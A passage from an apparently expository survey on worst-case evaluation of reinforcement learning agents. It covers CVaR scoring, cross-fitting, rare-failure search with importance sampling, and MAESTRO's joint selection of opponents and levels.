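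In single-robot JaxNav, all methods solved the great majority of the 10,000 levels, and their overall averages (α = 100%) were nearly equal. For a wide range of smaller values of α, SFL did better than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, and only the agents trained on nearly exact regret matched it. SFL plays many extra episodes to choose its levels, so the researchers gave it fewer training updates in JaxNav to keep its computing time in line with ACCEL's. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain SFL's lead.

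SFL lost its lead in Minigrid a year later, when Monette and colleagues used the same protocol. NCC did best by a wide margin on the worst levels when its adversary used true regret, which researchers can compute in Minigrid. This fits the earlier result that regret is a good target when it is exact. Monette and colleagues left out JaxNav because they considered its single-robot results highly saturated. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary, and Craftax, a survival game, the worst-level results roughly agreed with the ordinary ones, so testing on the worst levels does not always reveal large differences that an average hides.

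### Comparing two agents level by level

The protocol scores each agent on its own worst levels, so two agents with equal CVaR may fail in different places. For example, one may get lost in long corridors while the other clips walls in tight turns. Testing both on the first agent's worst levels would be unfair to that agent, because those levels were chosen for its failures.

Rutherford and colleagues therefore add a comparison on all 10,000 levels. They compute each training method's success rate on each level, averaged over the copies of each agent. They then plot the levels on a grid, with one method's success rate on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Brightness shows how many levels fall at each point. Levels that both methods always solve lie in the top right corner. If one method were at least as good as the other on every level, all levels would lie on the diagonal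 or on one side of it.

In JaxNav, most levels were solved by both SFL and the method it was compared with. Of the remaining levels, SFL did better on more of them than any other method it was compared with, but not on all of them. Because the success rates are averaged over copies, a rate of 50% could mean that every copy solves the level half the time, or that half of the copies always solve it and the others never do.

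Luck also scatters levels around the diagonal. Gilewicz and colleagues, whose benchmark of walking robots uses the same comparison, calculate how much scatter to expect with their 40 episodes per level for each method. If two identical policies both succeed half the time on every level, their measured success rates differ by about 9 percentage points on an average level. They tie on about 9% of the levels, and each appears to win on about 46%. A claim that one method "wins" on nearly half of all levels therefore means little without such a reference. The benchmark reports the average signed difference, which shows whether one method is better overall, and the average absolute difference, which shows whether the two methods are good at different levels.

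### Why the worst levels need a second round

Ranking levels by a few episodes selects for bad luck as well as difficulty. The binomial distribution gives the size of the error in the simulation by Gilewicz and colleagues, where the worst quarter of 2,000 equally hard levels appeared to score 0.19 instead of 0.5. The probability of exactly k successes in four episodes is

P(k) = C(4, k) × 0.5⁴ = C(4, k) / 16

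where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the four episodes succeed: 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 for k from 0 to 4. Multiplying by 2,000 gives the expected number of levels with each result.

| Successes in four episodes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of levels | 125 | 500 | 750 | 500 | 125 |

The worst quarter consists of 500 levels. It includes all 125 levels without a success and 375 of those with one, for which the measured success rate is 0.25. The average is

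(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.1875

or about 0.19, although no level is harder than any other.

More episodes reduce the error but don't remove it. With ten episodes per level, as in the maze protocol, the worst quarter of levels would appear to score 0.30. A smaller tail makes the error larger, and the worst 1% would appear to score 0.09. The error also differs between agents, and disappears for an agent that, on each level, either always succeeds or always fails. A comparison based on a single round would therefore unfairly lower the scores of agents whose results vary between episodes.

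Playing the selected levels again solves this problem. Gilewicz and colleagues use a variant called cross-fitting. Their robots play every level in two separate rounds of four episodes. The researchers rank the levels by the first round and score the worst quarter on the second, then swap the rounds and average the two scores. Cross-fitting uses every episode for both ranking and scoring, and a tester can change α later without running the agent again.

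A smaller error remains in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent always fails on 10 of 1,000 levels and succeeds half the time on the others, so its true CVaR at 1% is 0. After four episodes per level, about 62 of the other levels also have no successes. The ten levels selected from these 72 would mostly be ordinary ones, and a second round would give a score of about 0.43. With ten episodes per level in the first round, only about one ordinary level would have no successes, and the score would be about 0.05. On average, a second round therefore overestimates the CVaR, by an amount that depends on how well the first round identified the worst levels.

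The benchmark results for W01-TEK, a four-legged robot built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, show how much the correction matters. The best training method had an average success rate of 91.2% on gentle random terrain and the same cross-fitted score on the worst quarter of levels. If all of these levels are equally hard, scoring them on a single round of four episodes would have given about 71% for the worst quarter and falsely suggested a weakness. The same policies succeeded 93.4% of the time on flat ground, so most of their failures probably have little to do with the terrain. The commanded speed and direction also change from episode to episode.

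### Terrain of graded difficulty

The benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues covers walking robots rather than games, but its testing methods are useful here. It has 350 training runs, five for each of the fourteen curricula on each robot. An episode succeeds if the robot does not fall and ends at least about a metre from where it started, adjusted for the robot's size.

A level is a list of eight numbers between 0 and 1, which set the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and spacing of bumps, the width of gaps and the height and size of blocks. If θ is such a list and θ_flat describes flat ground, the level at difficulty d is

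θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

At d = 0 the ground is flat, at d = 0.25 every slope and obstacle has a quarter of its original strength, and at d = 1 the robot faces the original level. The quarter- and half-strength tests use the same 2,048 random levels, so the difference between their results shows the effect of strength alone. The full-strength test uses a separate draw of 2,048 levels.

The table shows two of the curricula. The stepwise curriculum, which is standard in robotics, adjusts the terrain based on how well the robots do. The other uses only random levels at a tenth of full strength.

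| Robot and curriculum | Quarter strength | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK, stepwise | 87.7% | 81.8% | 43.5% |
| W01-TEK, easy levels only | 90.2% | 81.8% | 37.8% |
| Barkour, stepwise | 60.1% | 29.2% | 5.0% |
| Barkour, easy levels only | 59.5% | 20.9% | 2.4% |

On W01-TEK, the curriculum that does better at quarter strength does worse at full strength. On Barkour, a robot designed at Google, the two curricula perform almost equally on gentle terrain but clearly differ at half strength. Testing at a single difficulty would not have shown either change.

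The difficulty also has to suit the robot. At full strength, no curriculum got above 5% on three of the five robots, which leaves little room for differences between methods. The commands themselves limit the score too. Some of them include turning, so a robot that followed its commands perfectly on flat ground would still end up too close to the start in some episodes. For the Unitree Go1, the highest possible success rate is therefore roughly 70%, and the best curriculum came close to it, with 64.0% at quarter strength.

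Domain randomisation at full strength trains robots on the same kind of level used in the hardest test, but with the Go1 it succeeded on only 3.9% of these levels, compared with 19.1% for the stepwise curriculum. A robot that falls almost immediately on every level has little chance to learn to walk.

Scoring the methods on their worst quarter of levels seldom changed the ranking, unlike in the mazes. At quarter strength, the methods with the best cross-fitted CVaR were also in the group with the best averages on four of the five robots. The methods that solved more levels did not do so by performing worse on the hardest ones. But rare failures could have gone unnoticed, because a quarter of the levels is a large share and a ranking based on four episodes per level is imprecise.

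### Raising one feature at a time

Gilewicz and colleagues measure capability envelopes, which record how strong a single feature can get before the success rate falls to 50%. Unlike an average over mixed terrain, these envelopes show which obstacle stops a robot. The researchers use 64 levels at each strength and interpolate between the tested strengths.

With the stepwise curriculum, the Go1 could climb stairs with steps of up to 4.1 cm and cross gaps of up to 2.1 cm, and it handled slopes and rough ground throughout the tested range. Two other robots, Go2 and Spot, failed at even the narrowest gap with every curriculum. Developers can act on such results more easily than on a single success rate because the results show which obstacle to include in the next round of training.

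The method's 50% threshold hides weak but real abilities. One version of PAIRED scored zero on every feature with the Go1, because the robot succeeded in only 38.7% of episodes even on flat ground. It still solved 24.6% of the random levels at quarter strength.

Raising one feature at a time also misses failures caused by several moderate obstacles together. After training with the stepwise curriculum, W01-TEK could handle slopes, stairs, bumps and blocks up to the end of the tested range, and gaps almost as far. But it succeeded only 43.5% of the time on random levels at full strength, where a typical feature is well below its maximum.

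### When the generator changes

The same generator produced all of these random levels and most of the training levels. To test robots on something new, Gilewicz and colleagues built seven types of regular terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and blocks. None of the curricula included these terrains. The leading method changed on three robots, Go1, Go2 and Barkour.

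| Robot | Leader on random terrain | Leader on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL scored by learning progress (64.0%, 40.4%) | Stepwise curriculum (62.3%, 45.8%) |
| Go2 | Stepwise curriculum (34.1%, 27.7%) | ACCEL (27.8%, 33.4%) |
| Barkour | Stepwise curriculum (60.1%, 42.8%) | PLR scored by learnability (31.1%, 45.2%) |

*In brackets: success rate on random terrain at quarter strength, then on held-out terrain. "Learning progress" is the rise in an agent's reward on a level since its last visit.*

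Five runs each are too few to separate the two leaders on Go1 on random terrain, or the two leaders on Barkour on held-out terrain. On Barkour, PLR with learnability scoring solved about half as many random levels as the stepwise curriculum but did at least as well on held-out terrain.

Gaps explain the reversal better than obstacle size does. In the single-feature tests, Barkour robots trained with PLR scored by learnability could not cross even the narrowest gap, while those trained with the stepwise curriculum could cross 1.4 cm. Almost every random level contains gaps, but only one of the seven held-out terrain types does, so this weakness lowers the PLR robots' scores on nearly all random levels but on only about a seventh of the new terrain. The held-out obstacles are also larger than those on random terrain at quarter strength, but size is a less likely explanation because the stepwise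 curriculum stayed ahead on Barkour on random levels at half and full strength.

In mazes too, the maximum number of obstacles can change which agent has the best worst-case result. Rutherford and colleagues repeated their test with this limit halved, from 60 walls to 30 in Minigrid and from 60% of the map to 30% in JaxNav. SFL kept its clear lead in JaxNav. In Minigrid the methods became almost equal, and variants of PLR and ACCEL that train only on stored levels did slightly better than SFL on the worst few per cent of levels. The researchers' explanation is that a Minigrid maze needs many walls to be confusing, while a JaxNav robot has momentum and can hit a wall even on a fairly empty map.

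### Failures too rare for the sample

A random sample can estimate the average over the worst 1% of the levels a generator produces, but it is unlikely to contain the worst level. The JaxNav test uses 10,000 levels. Even if the outer ring of cells is always wall, the other 81 cells allow more than 10²⁴ arrangements, before counting the positions of the robot and the goal.

If an agent fails on one level in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 levels has about a 37% chance of including none of the levels it fails on. If it fails on one in 100,000, the chance is about 90%. Even if the sample includes one such level, the CVaR at 1% averages it with 99 others, so a complete failure there lowers the score by at most one percentage point. To measure failures this rare, a tester would have to steer the search towards them.

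## Rare failures in a racing simulator and a humanoid

A failure too rare to appear in a random sample of levels still matters if it is very harmful. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a company for which one crash by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company should not release a car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles. To show by ordinary testing that the car is safe enough, the company would have to drive it at least 100 million miles.

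The researchers distinguish failure search from risk estimation. Failure search looks for any one episode in which the agent fails, so that developers can study the failure or train on it. Risk estimation measures how often the agent fails on levels that come up normally.

The experiments used two simulators. In TORCS, a car-racing game, a level is the shape of a track, and the agent fails if its car hits a wall. In the other simulator, the agent controls a human-like body that has to stay standing. A level is the body's starting pose, and the agent fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The poses came from successful runs by another agent, so a good enough player could probably stay standing from all of them.

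### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share ε of random episodes. The chance that n independent episodes contain no failure is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε)

With n = 1/ε episodes, this chance is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. For 95% confidence, the chance has to fall to 5%:

e^(−nε) = 0.05, so nε = ln 20 ≈ 3 and ε ≈ 3/n

An agent with no failures in n random episodes therefore has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace this "rule of three" to papers from 1981 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

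By this rule, the car company would need to drive 300 million miles without a crash. An agent that solves all of 10,000 random mazes could still fail in up to 3 of every 10,000.

The rule bounds the average failure rate, not the worst case. An agent with no failures in 300,000 episodes may still fail every time on a particular level, as long as that level comes up less than about once in 100,000 episodes.

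### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Testers could find failures sooner if they knew which levels were hard. But the finished humanoid agents fail too rarely to train a neural network to predict this from their failures. The median agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 test episodes would provide about three examples.

Uesato and colleagues instead used records from the agent's own training, when it was weaker and failed more often. Each record contains the level, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its moves to explore, and whether it failed. The researchers trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure. They left out the start of training, when the agent failed almost everywhere, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and 200,000 for the humanoid. To test the finished agent, they used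 the network's predictions for the end of training. Making these predictions requires no new episodes, because the training records already exist.

The predictions can be far too high and still be useful, because failure search and risk estimation need only the relative risks of different scenarios. Suppose an early agent crashes on 20% of tracks with tight bends and 2% of tracks with gentle bends, while the finished agent crashes on 0.2% and 0.02%. A predictor trained only on the early agent overestimates both rates a hundredfold, but it correctly shows that tight bends are ten times as dangerous as gentle ones.

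The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. If it fails in new ways, the predictor will select the wrong levels to test.

### Finding a first failure

For each test episode, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. They repeated this with a fresh draw until the agent failed. Every track and pose came from the usual generator, so random testing could in principle have found the same failures. The fresh draws add variety, which helps if the predictor is badly wrong about some tracks or poses.

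| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Levels chosen with the predictor | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |

*Expected number of episodes until the first failure. Each figure is the median over five agents.*

The same figures show how much a success rate depends on the choice of levels. The median humanoid agent stayed standing in about 99.999% of random episodes but only about 97% of the chosen ones. For the median driving agent, the rates were 99.9% and 80%.

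The search also saved time. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor first. For driving, it fell from 2.7 hours to about one minute, plus five minutes of training.

A simpler method is to replay the levels on which the agent failed during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 33 using the predictor, and one of the five agents did not fail again on any of the replayed levels. An agent can learn to handle the levels it practised on and still fail on similar ones.

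### Estimating the failure rate

The predictor favoured levels where failure was likely, so one failure in 33 chosen episodes does not mean that the agent has a 3% failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this bias by weighting each failure.

Suppose one level in 100 is hard, and the agent fails on hard levels 1% of the time and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so random testing produces about one failure in 10,000 episodes. Testing only hard levels produces about one failure in 100 episodes, which overstates the overall rate by a factor of 100. Hard levels make up 1% of random levels but 100% of this test, so testers can correct the estimate by giving each failure a weight of 0.01/1 = 0.01. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which matches the overall rate.

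The estimate is also much more precise. A run of 10,000 random episodes has a 37% chance of producing no failures, while the same number of episodes on hard levels produces about 100, give or take 10.

In general, let g(s) be the probability that the generator produces level s, and q(s) the probability that the test uses it. If c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from n episodes is

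estimate = [w(s₁)c₁ + … + w(sₙ)cₙ] / n, with w(s) = g(s)/q(s)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is the true failure rate. If f(s) is the agent's true failure rate on level s, this average is

Σ q(s) × [g(s)/q(s)] × f(s) = Σ g(s) × f(s)

The q(s) cancels, so a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the test has some chance of using every level on which the agent can fail.

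Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(s) is proportional to g(s) × √f(s). A level on which the agent always fails is then sampled twice as often as an equally common level on which it fails a quarter of the time. Since f(s) is unknown, they draw a random level and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate instead.

They then counted the episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Driving needed 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it. The humanoid needed 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 without it, which is more than the roughly 275,000 episodes of its training. The savings are smaller than in failure search because an estimate has to cover all the common kinds of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure.

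The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end, so the test could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would not have worked, because reliability rose and fell during training.

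To check these choices, the researchers ran each version for 160,000 random episodes, which took 231 days of processor time in total. Two versions never failed, so the researchers counted each as failing once in 160,000 episodes and called this conservative. But by the 3/n rule, the two versions' true failure rates could be as high as one in 53,000.

### Old failures and new ones

The accurate estimates suggest that the finished agents in these two tasks did fail in similar ways to their earlier versions. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried the same search on three other tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright as it walks, and driving along a road using camera images. The agents failed on 13, 1 and 5 levels respectively out of 100 chosen with the predictor. They failed on 1 out of 100 random levels in each task,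 so the predictor did not help with the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella attribute this to the 47 continuous numbers that describe the humanoid's starting position, because random draws from such a large space seldom include a really difficult position.

Their own tool, Indago, starts from levels that caused failures in training and keeps changing them to raise the predicted chance of failure. Its most productive version found 27, 4 and 42 failures per 100 levels. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago with a second goal of making the levels differ from one another. Biagiola and Tonella also trained the agents further on the levels where the agents had failed. The agents learned to succeed there, so these levels were difficult but not impossible.

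They then trained new agents in a way that made old failures poor predictors of new ones. Replaying the old failures produced only 1, 1 and 2 failures per 100 levels in the three tasks, about the same as random testing in the first two. A predictor trained on near-misses, measured for example by how close the humanoid came to falling, found 3, 12 and 10. Near-misses are therefore useful when failures are scarce, but someone has to define a near-miss for each task.

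In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly. They took levels from the training records of agents for the same three tasks and ran the finished agents on those levels again.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in training, passed now | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, failed now | 20 | 406 | 291 |
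| Failure rate now on levels failed in training | about 40% | about 41% | about 62% |
| Failure rate now on levels passed in training | about 0.5% | about 4% | about 6% |

*The last two rows are calculated from the counts and the overall failure rates.*

The finished agents were roughly ten times as likely to fail on levels they had failed in training as on levels they had passed, and the difference was much larger in parking. Failures in training are therefore a good but incomplete guide to later ones, since more than half of the finished humanoid agent's failures were on levels it had passed in training. Some of these changes between passing and failing may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each level only once and the outcome can vary.

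Xu and colleagues also built a better predictor. Earlier predictors estimate the chance of failure directly from a description of the level. Theirs learns from the training records how the agent acts and how the situation changes from one time step to the next. It then generates several complete episodes on a new level, without running the real simulator, and scores the level by how likely these episodes are to end in failure.

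Each method could run 50 levels in the real simulator, and only failures missing from the training records counted. The new predictor found on average 14.5 failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best other method. That is 29%, 22% and 79% more, although the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Generating whole episodes helped most in driving, where a crash depends on how the car arrives at a bend. It made almost no difference for the humanoid, probably because the starting position largely determines whether the humanoid falls.

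These scores only rank the levels. Xu and colleagues did not use them to estimate failure rates.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

A failure search can succeed even if the predictor overlooks some kinds of failure, but a risk estimate can then be badly wrong. Suppose the earlier example also contains a second kind of hard level, as common and dangerous as the first, which the predictor does not recognise. The true failure rate is now 0.0002. Testers who run only the first kind get an estimate of 0.0001, and repeating the test gives them about the same answer.

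Suppose the testers instead draw 1% of their test levels at random. Levels of the second kind then make up 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the test, so a failure on one of them has a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. In 10,000 episodes, the testers run about one such level, and the agent has a 1% chance of failing on it. In about 99 tests out of 100, they see no failure of this kind and report half the true rate. In the remaining test, one failure adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, making it about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but almost no single test gives a result close to the true rate.

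*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) measured its effect on a simulated pendulum that a hand-written controller keeps upright against random pushes. The pendulum falls about twice in 100,000 runs, to the left or the right. A standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the pushes towards those that caused failures, learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points over ten repetitions, so close agreement between repeated estimates does not prove that they are right.

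Delecki and colleagues' own method chooses each push according to the pendulum's current angle and speed. It can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is leaning, so it covers falls to both sides. Its estimates were 4% too low on average, with a spread of 6 percentage points. Most of the systems they tested had hand-written controllers, so the results are weaker evidence about learned policies.

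A common safeguard is to draw a larger share of the test levels at random. If half of them are random, no weight can exceed 2, because every level comes up at least half as often as in ordinary random testing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture to measure rare errors in language models. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines a mixture with a search for dangerous starting states, then calculates a high-confidence limit on the failure rate.

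Limiting the weights prevents wild estimates, but it does not help testers find failures the predictor misses. In the example, 5,000 random episodes would include about 50 levels of the second kind, and the chance of seeing at least one failure among them is only 39%. For failures the predictor does not recognise, the test is no better than random testing with half the episodes, and the 3/n rule still applies.

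As a similar precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test of equal size alongside the one that uses the predictor, and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Their humanoid predictor also assigns a higher chance of failure to poses unlike any in the training records, which makes it less likely to miss a new kind of failure.

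He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, rely less on weaker agents. They train the predictor on the current policy's own episodes and collect new ones as the policy improves. Their simulated Go2, one of the four-legged robots in the terrain tests, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 2,800 episodes per failure. To learn more from each failure, the researchers label the last time steps before it as dangerous. They then choose dangerous terrain more often as the robot walks, but every type of terrain can still appear.

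He and colleagues also used the predictor to improve the robot. They trained a second policy on the dangerous terrain and switched to it when the predicted risk was high. The estimated failure rate fell to about 1.5 in 10,000.

Their results on a real robot arm, which had to pick up and move a banana, were much less precise. The estimated failure rate was 3.7% with their method and 8.5% when the extra training data came from random scenarios. Both estimates came from 50 trials with such uneven weights that they carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted trials, which is too few to be confident that the difference is real.

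## Laser tag and car racing with opponent and level chosen together

The driving and humanoid agents in the previous section had no opponent, so a search for their failures only had to cover levels. A two-player game has many more scenarios, because every level can be paired with every opponent. The worst pairing may include neither the level nor the opponent that looks hardest on its own. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore developed MAESTRO, a training method that chooses level and opponent together, and tested it in laser tag and two-car racing.

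### Open ground and corridors

The laser tag game uses a grid of 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 squares, with walls on up to half of them. Each of the two players sees only the 5-by-5 area in front of it and can turn, step forward, shoot or wait. The episode ends at the first hit, when the shooter gains 1 point and the other player loses 1.

As with the two cats in the maze, the difficulty of a level depends on the opponent. An empty grid is harder than one with walls when an attacker runs straight at the agent, because the agent has no wall to wait behind. It can be easier when the opponent is a guard, because the agent can go around and shoot from behind, while in a guarded corridor it may have to walk into the line of fire.

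Adding walls therefore helps the agent against the attacker but hurts it against the guard. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other.

### A table of twelve scenarios

Samvelyan and colleagues use an invented example to show how an interaction between opponent and level can affect a search. The example gives an agent's regret against three opponents on four levels.

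| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of the levels, and C has the highest of the opponents. A tester who uses these averages to choose the level and opponent separately will pick level 3 against C, where the regret is 0.4. This misses the worst scenario, level 1 against A, where the regret is 0.6. Level 1 ties with level 4 for the lowest average among the levels, and A ties with B for the lowest among the opponents.

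Varying one factor at a time also misses the worst case. If the tester starts from level 3 against C, changing only the opponent leaves the regret at 0.4, and changing only the level gives 0.2 or 0.4. After six of the twelve scenarios, the tester would conclude that 0.4 is the worst case. Finding the 0.6, or the 0.5 on level 2 against B, requires changing both factors at once.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the condition under which averages fully explain a table of scores for agents and tasks. Each score has to equal the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty, with no further effect of the combination. The same reasoning applies to opponents and levels. The overall average in the table above is 0.333, so without an interaction the regret on level 1 against A would be

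0.325 + 0.3 − 0.333 = 0.29

which would tie for the lowest value in the table. The actual regret is 0.31 higher.

The StarCraft benchmarks have this weakness to different degrees. SMACv2 varies the teams and starting positions but keeps one enemy script. SMAC-HARD has many scripts and 23 maps, but it averages win rates over the scripts, which can hide a very poor result against one script on one map. Testing every combination soon requires a lot of computation, since eight opponents and 10,000 levels make 80,000 scenarios before any repeats.

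### How MAESTRO chooses scenarios

MAESTRO trains a single agent, the student, and from time to time saves a frozen copy of it. These copies form a population of opponents. Each opponent has its own store of up to 1,000 levels, on which the student's estimated regret against that opponent was highest. An episode of training then has three steps:

1. MAESTRO usually picks the opponent whose store contains the level with the highest regret. Every other opponent keeps a small chance. With eight opponents, the favourite comes up 91% of the time and each of the others 1.25%.
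2. Half the time, the student plays a level from that opponent's store and learns from it. Otherwise it plays a new random level, without learning.
3. MAESTRO estimates the student's regret and updates the opponent's store.

The opponents have to be frozen because a regret estimate becomes outdated if the opponent keeps learning.

The search covers only a small part of the possible scenarios because all the opponents are earlier versions of the student. You, Ha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that such a population lacks diverse strategies. The regret estimates are also unreliable. MAESTRO uses MaxMC in laser tag and positive value loss in racing, and both scores were poor at picking out useful levels in JaxNav. Newer work on one-player levels is replacing these scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended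 Worlds* (2026) chooses levels that the agent solves only sometimes, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes a new estimate of regret.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Samvelyan and colleagues prove a theorem about two-player zero-sum games. It applies once training has settled, meaning that the student cannot improve its average result on the scenarios it meets and no other scenarios would give it more regret. The student then plays an equilibrium strategy of a game in which only the opponent knows the level beforehand. If both players can see everything, the student plays a Nash equilibrium on every level that still comes up in training.

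Practice falls short of these conditions. Nobody has shown that training reaches such a state, and Samvelyan's thesis, which appeared online in December 2025, still lists this as an open question. The theorem assumes exact regret and a choice among all possible opponents, while MAESTRO estimates regret and chooses among past copies of the agent. Players in both test games see only part of the level. The racing game also rewards both cars for reaching the same piece of track, so one car's gain is not the other's loss.

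The proof also assumes that the opponent that causes the most regret is the one that does best against the student, but these can be different opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a student that plays each move a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone. Yet its regret against an opponent that always plays rock is 1 point per round, because always playing paper would win every time. The guarantee therefore holds only if the opponents also play as well as possible against the student. Regret can be high even when an agent isn't losing, so a tester who wants to know how badly it can lose should look at its actual results too.

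### Matches between all the trained agents

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six methods that choose levels and opponents separately. These methods choose levels either at random or with PLR, which replays levels with high estimated regret. They choose opponents through self-play, which uses the current agent; fictitious self-play, which uses all earlier versions of the agent equally often; or prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours the earlier versions that are hardest to beat.

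The trained agents then played one another, a test known as cross-play. For each pair of methods, every agent trained with one method played every agent trained with the other for five episodes on each test level.

| | Laser tag | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Test levels | 13 designed by people | 21 Formula 1 tracks |
| Agents per method | 10 | 5 |
| Episodes per pair of methods | 10 × 10 × 13 × 5 = 6,500 | 5 × 5 × 21 × 5 = 2,625 |

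None of the agents had trained on these levels or against agents from the other methods. An older paper, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), shows why unfamiliar opponents matter. It describes pairs of agents that learned laser tag together on one map. In this version, a player earned a point for hitting the other twice, and the other player lost nothing, so the combined score could rise or fall. When agents met players from another training run that differed only in its random seed, the combined score fell by 34%, 62.5% and 72% on three maps of increasing size. In a game where the players only collected apples, it fell by 0.3%.

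MAESTRO's agents had the highest average score in both laser tag and racing. In racing they also outperformed each of the six other methods and spent less time on the grass beside the track.

MAESTRO chooses past opponents by the regret on their stored levels. Two variants also kept a separate store of levels for each opponent, but one picked past opponents at random and the other picked them by win rate. The full method learned faster than either variant and produced more robust agents, so choosing opponents by regret contributed to its advantage.

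The levels MAESTRO chose also changed with the opponents. In laser tag, the grids grew at first, as the student learned to navigate mazes. Once stronger opponents joined the population, large mazes produced less regret, and MAESTRO moved to smaller grids with many walls, where the players meet sooner. PLR also shifted towards dense walls but did not shrink the grids as much.

### Specialists and measured regret

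In another test, MAESTRO's agents played against specialists, each trained only on the level where the match took place. The test used four levels in laser tag and three in racing. MAESTRO's agents had never seen these levels and had trained for the same number of updates as the specialists, but they still won on average in both games.

This is good evidence that familiarity with a level does not make up for a narrow range of experience. It is weaker evidence about worst-case performance, because the specialists had not trained against MAESTRO's agents and so could not learn those agents' particular weaknesses. A specialist trained against one frozen MAESTRO agent would be a harder test, since it would approximate a best response to that agent on that level.

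Samvelyan and colleagues also checked whether real regret tables resemble their invented one. They estimated a fully trained MAESTRO student's regret on 16 random levels against every opponent in its population. In both games, combining the level and the opponent with the highest average regret did not give the pair with the highest regret.

Noise could produce part of this pattern, because the highest of many estimates can easily lie outside the row and column with the highest averages even when opponent and level don't interact. Replaying the top pairs, as in the maze tests, would show whether their regret stays high. The shift to smaller grids during training is also evidence of an interaction, and it doesn't rely on a single extreme cell.

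### What a round-robin average supports

The main results are round-robin averages of an agent's scores against all the other methods on all test levels, so they do not measure worst-case performance. In laser tag, an agent meets 60 agents from the six other methods on 13 levels, which makes 780 combinations of opponent and level. An agent that always lost to the ten agents from one method on one level and won everywhere else would still have an average win rate of 98.7%.

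*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* contains a real example of this problem. When its five agents faced many learned attackers, an agent that sometimes failed catastrophically ranked first by both mean and median, above the one that never did. Samvelyan's thesis argues that consistent performance is better than excellent results with occasional catastrophic failures, but it evaluates MAESTRO with the same averages as before.

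A round-robin average also depends on who takes part. Balduzzi and colleagues give the results of games among three Go programs. Two are versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network (V) and the other a policy network (P), and the third is an older program called Zen. V usually beats P, P always beats Zen, and Zen usually beats V. The last column below shows what would happen if two more copies of P joined the tournament, assuming copies win half their games against each other.

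| | Against V | Against P | Against Zen | Average | Average with two more copies of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
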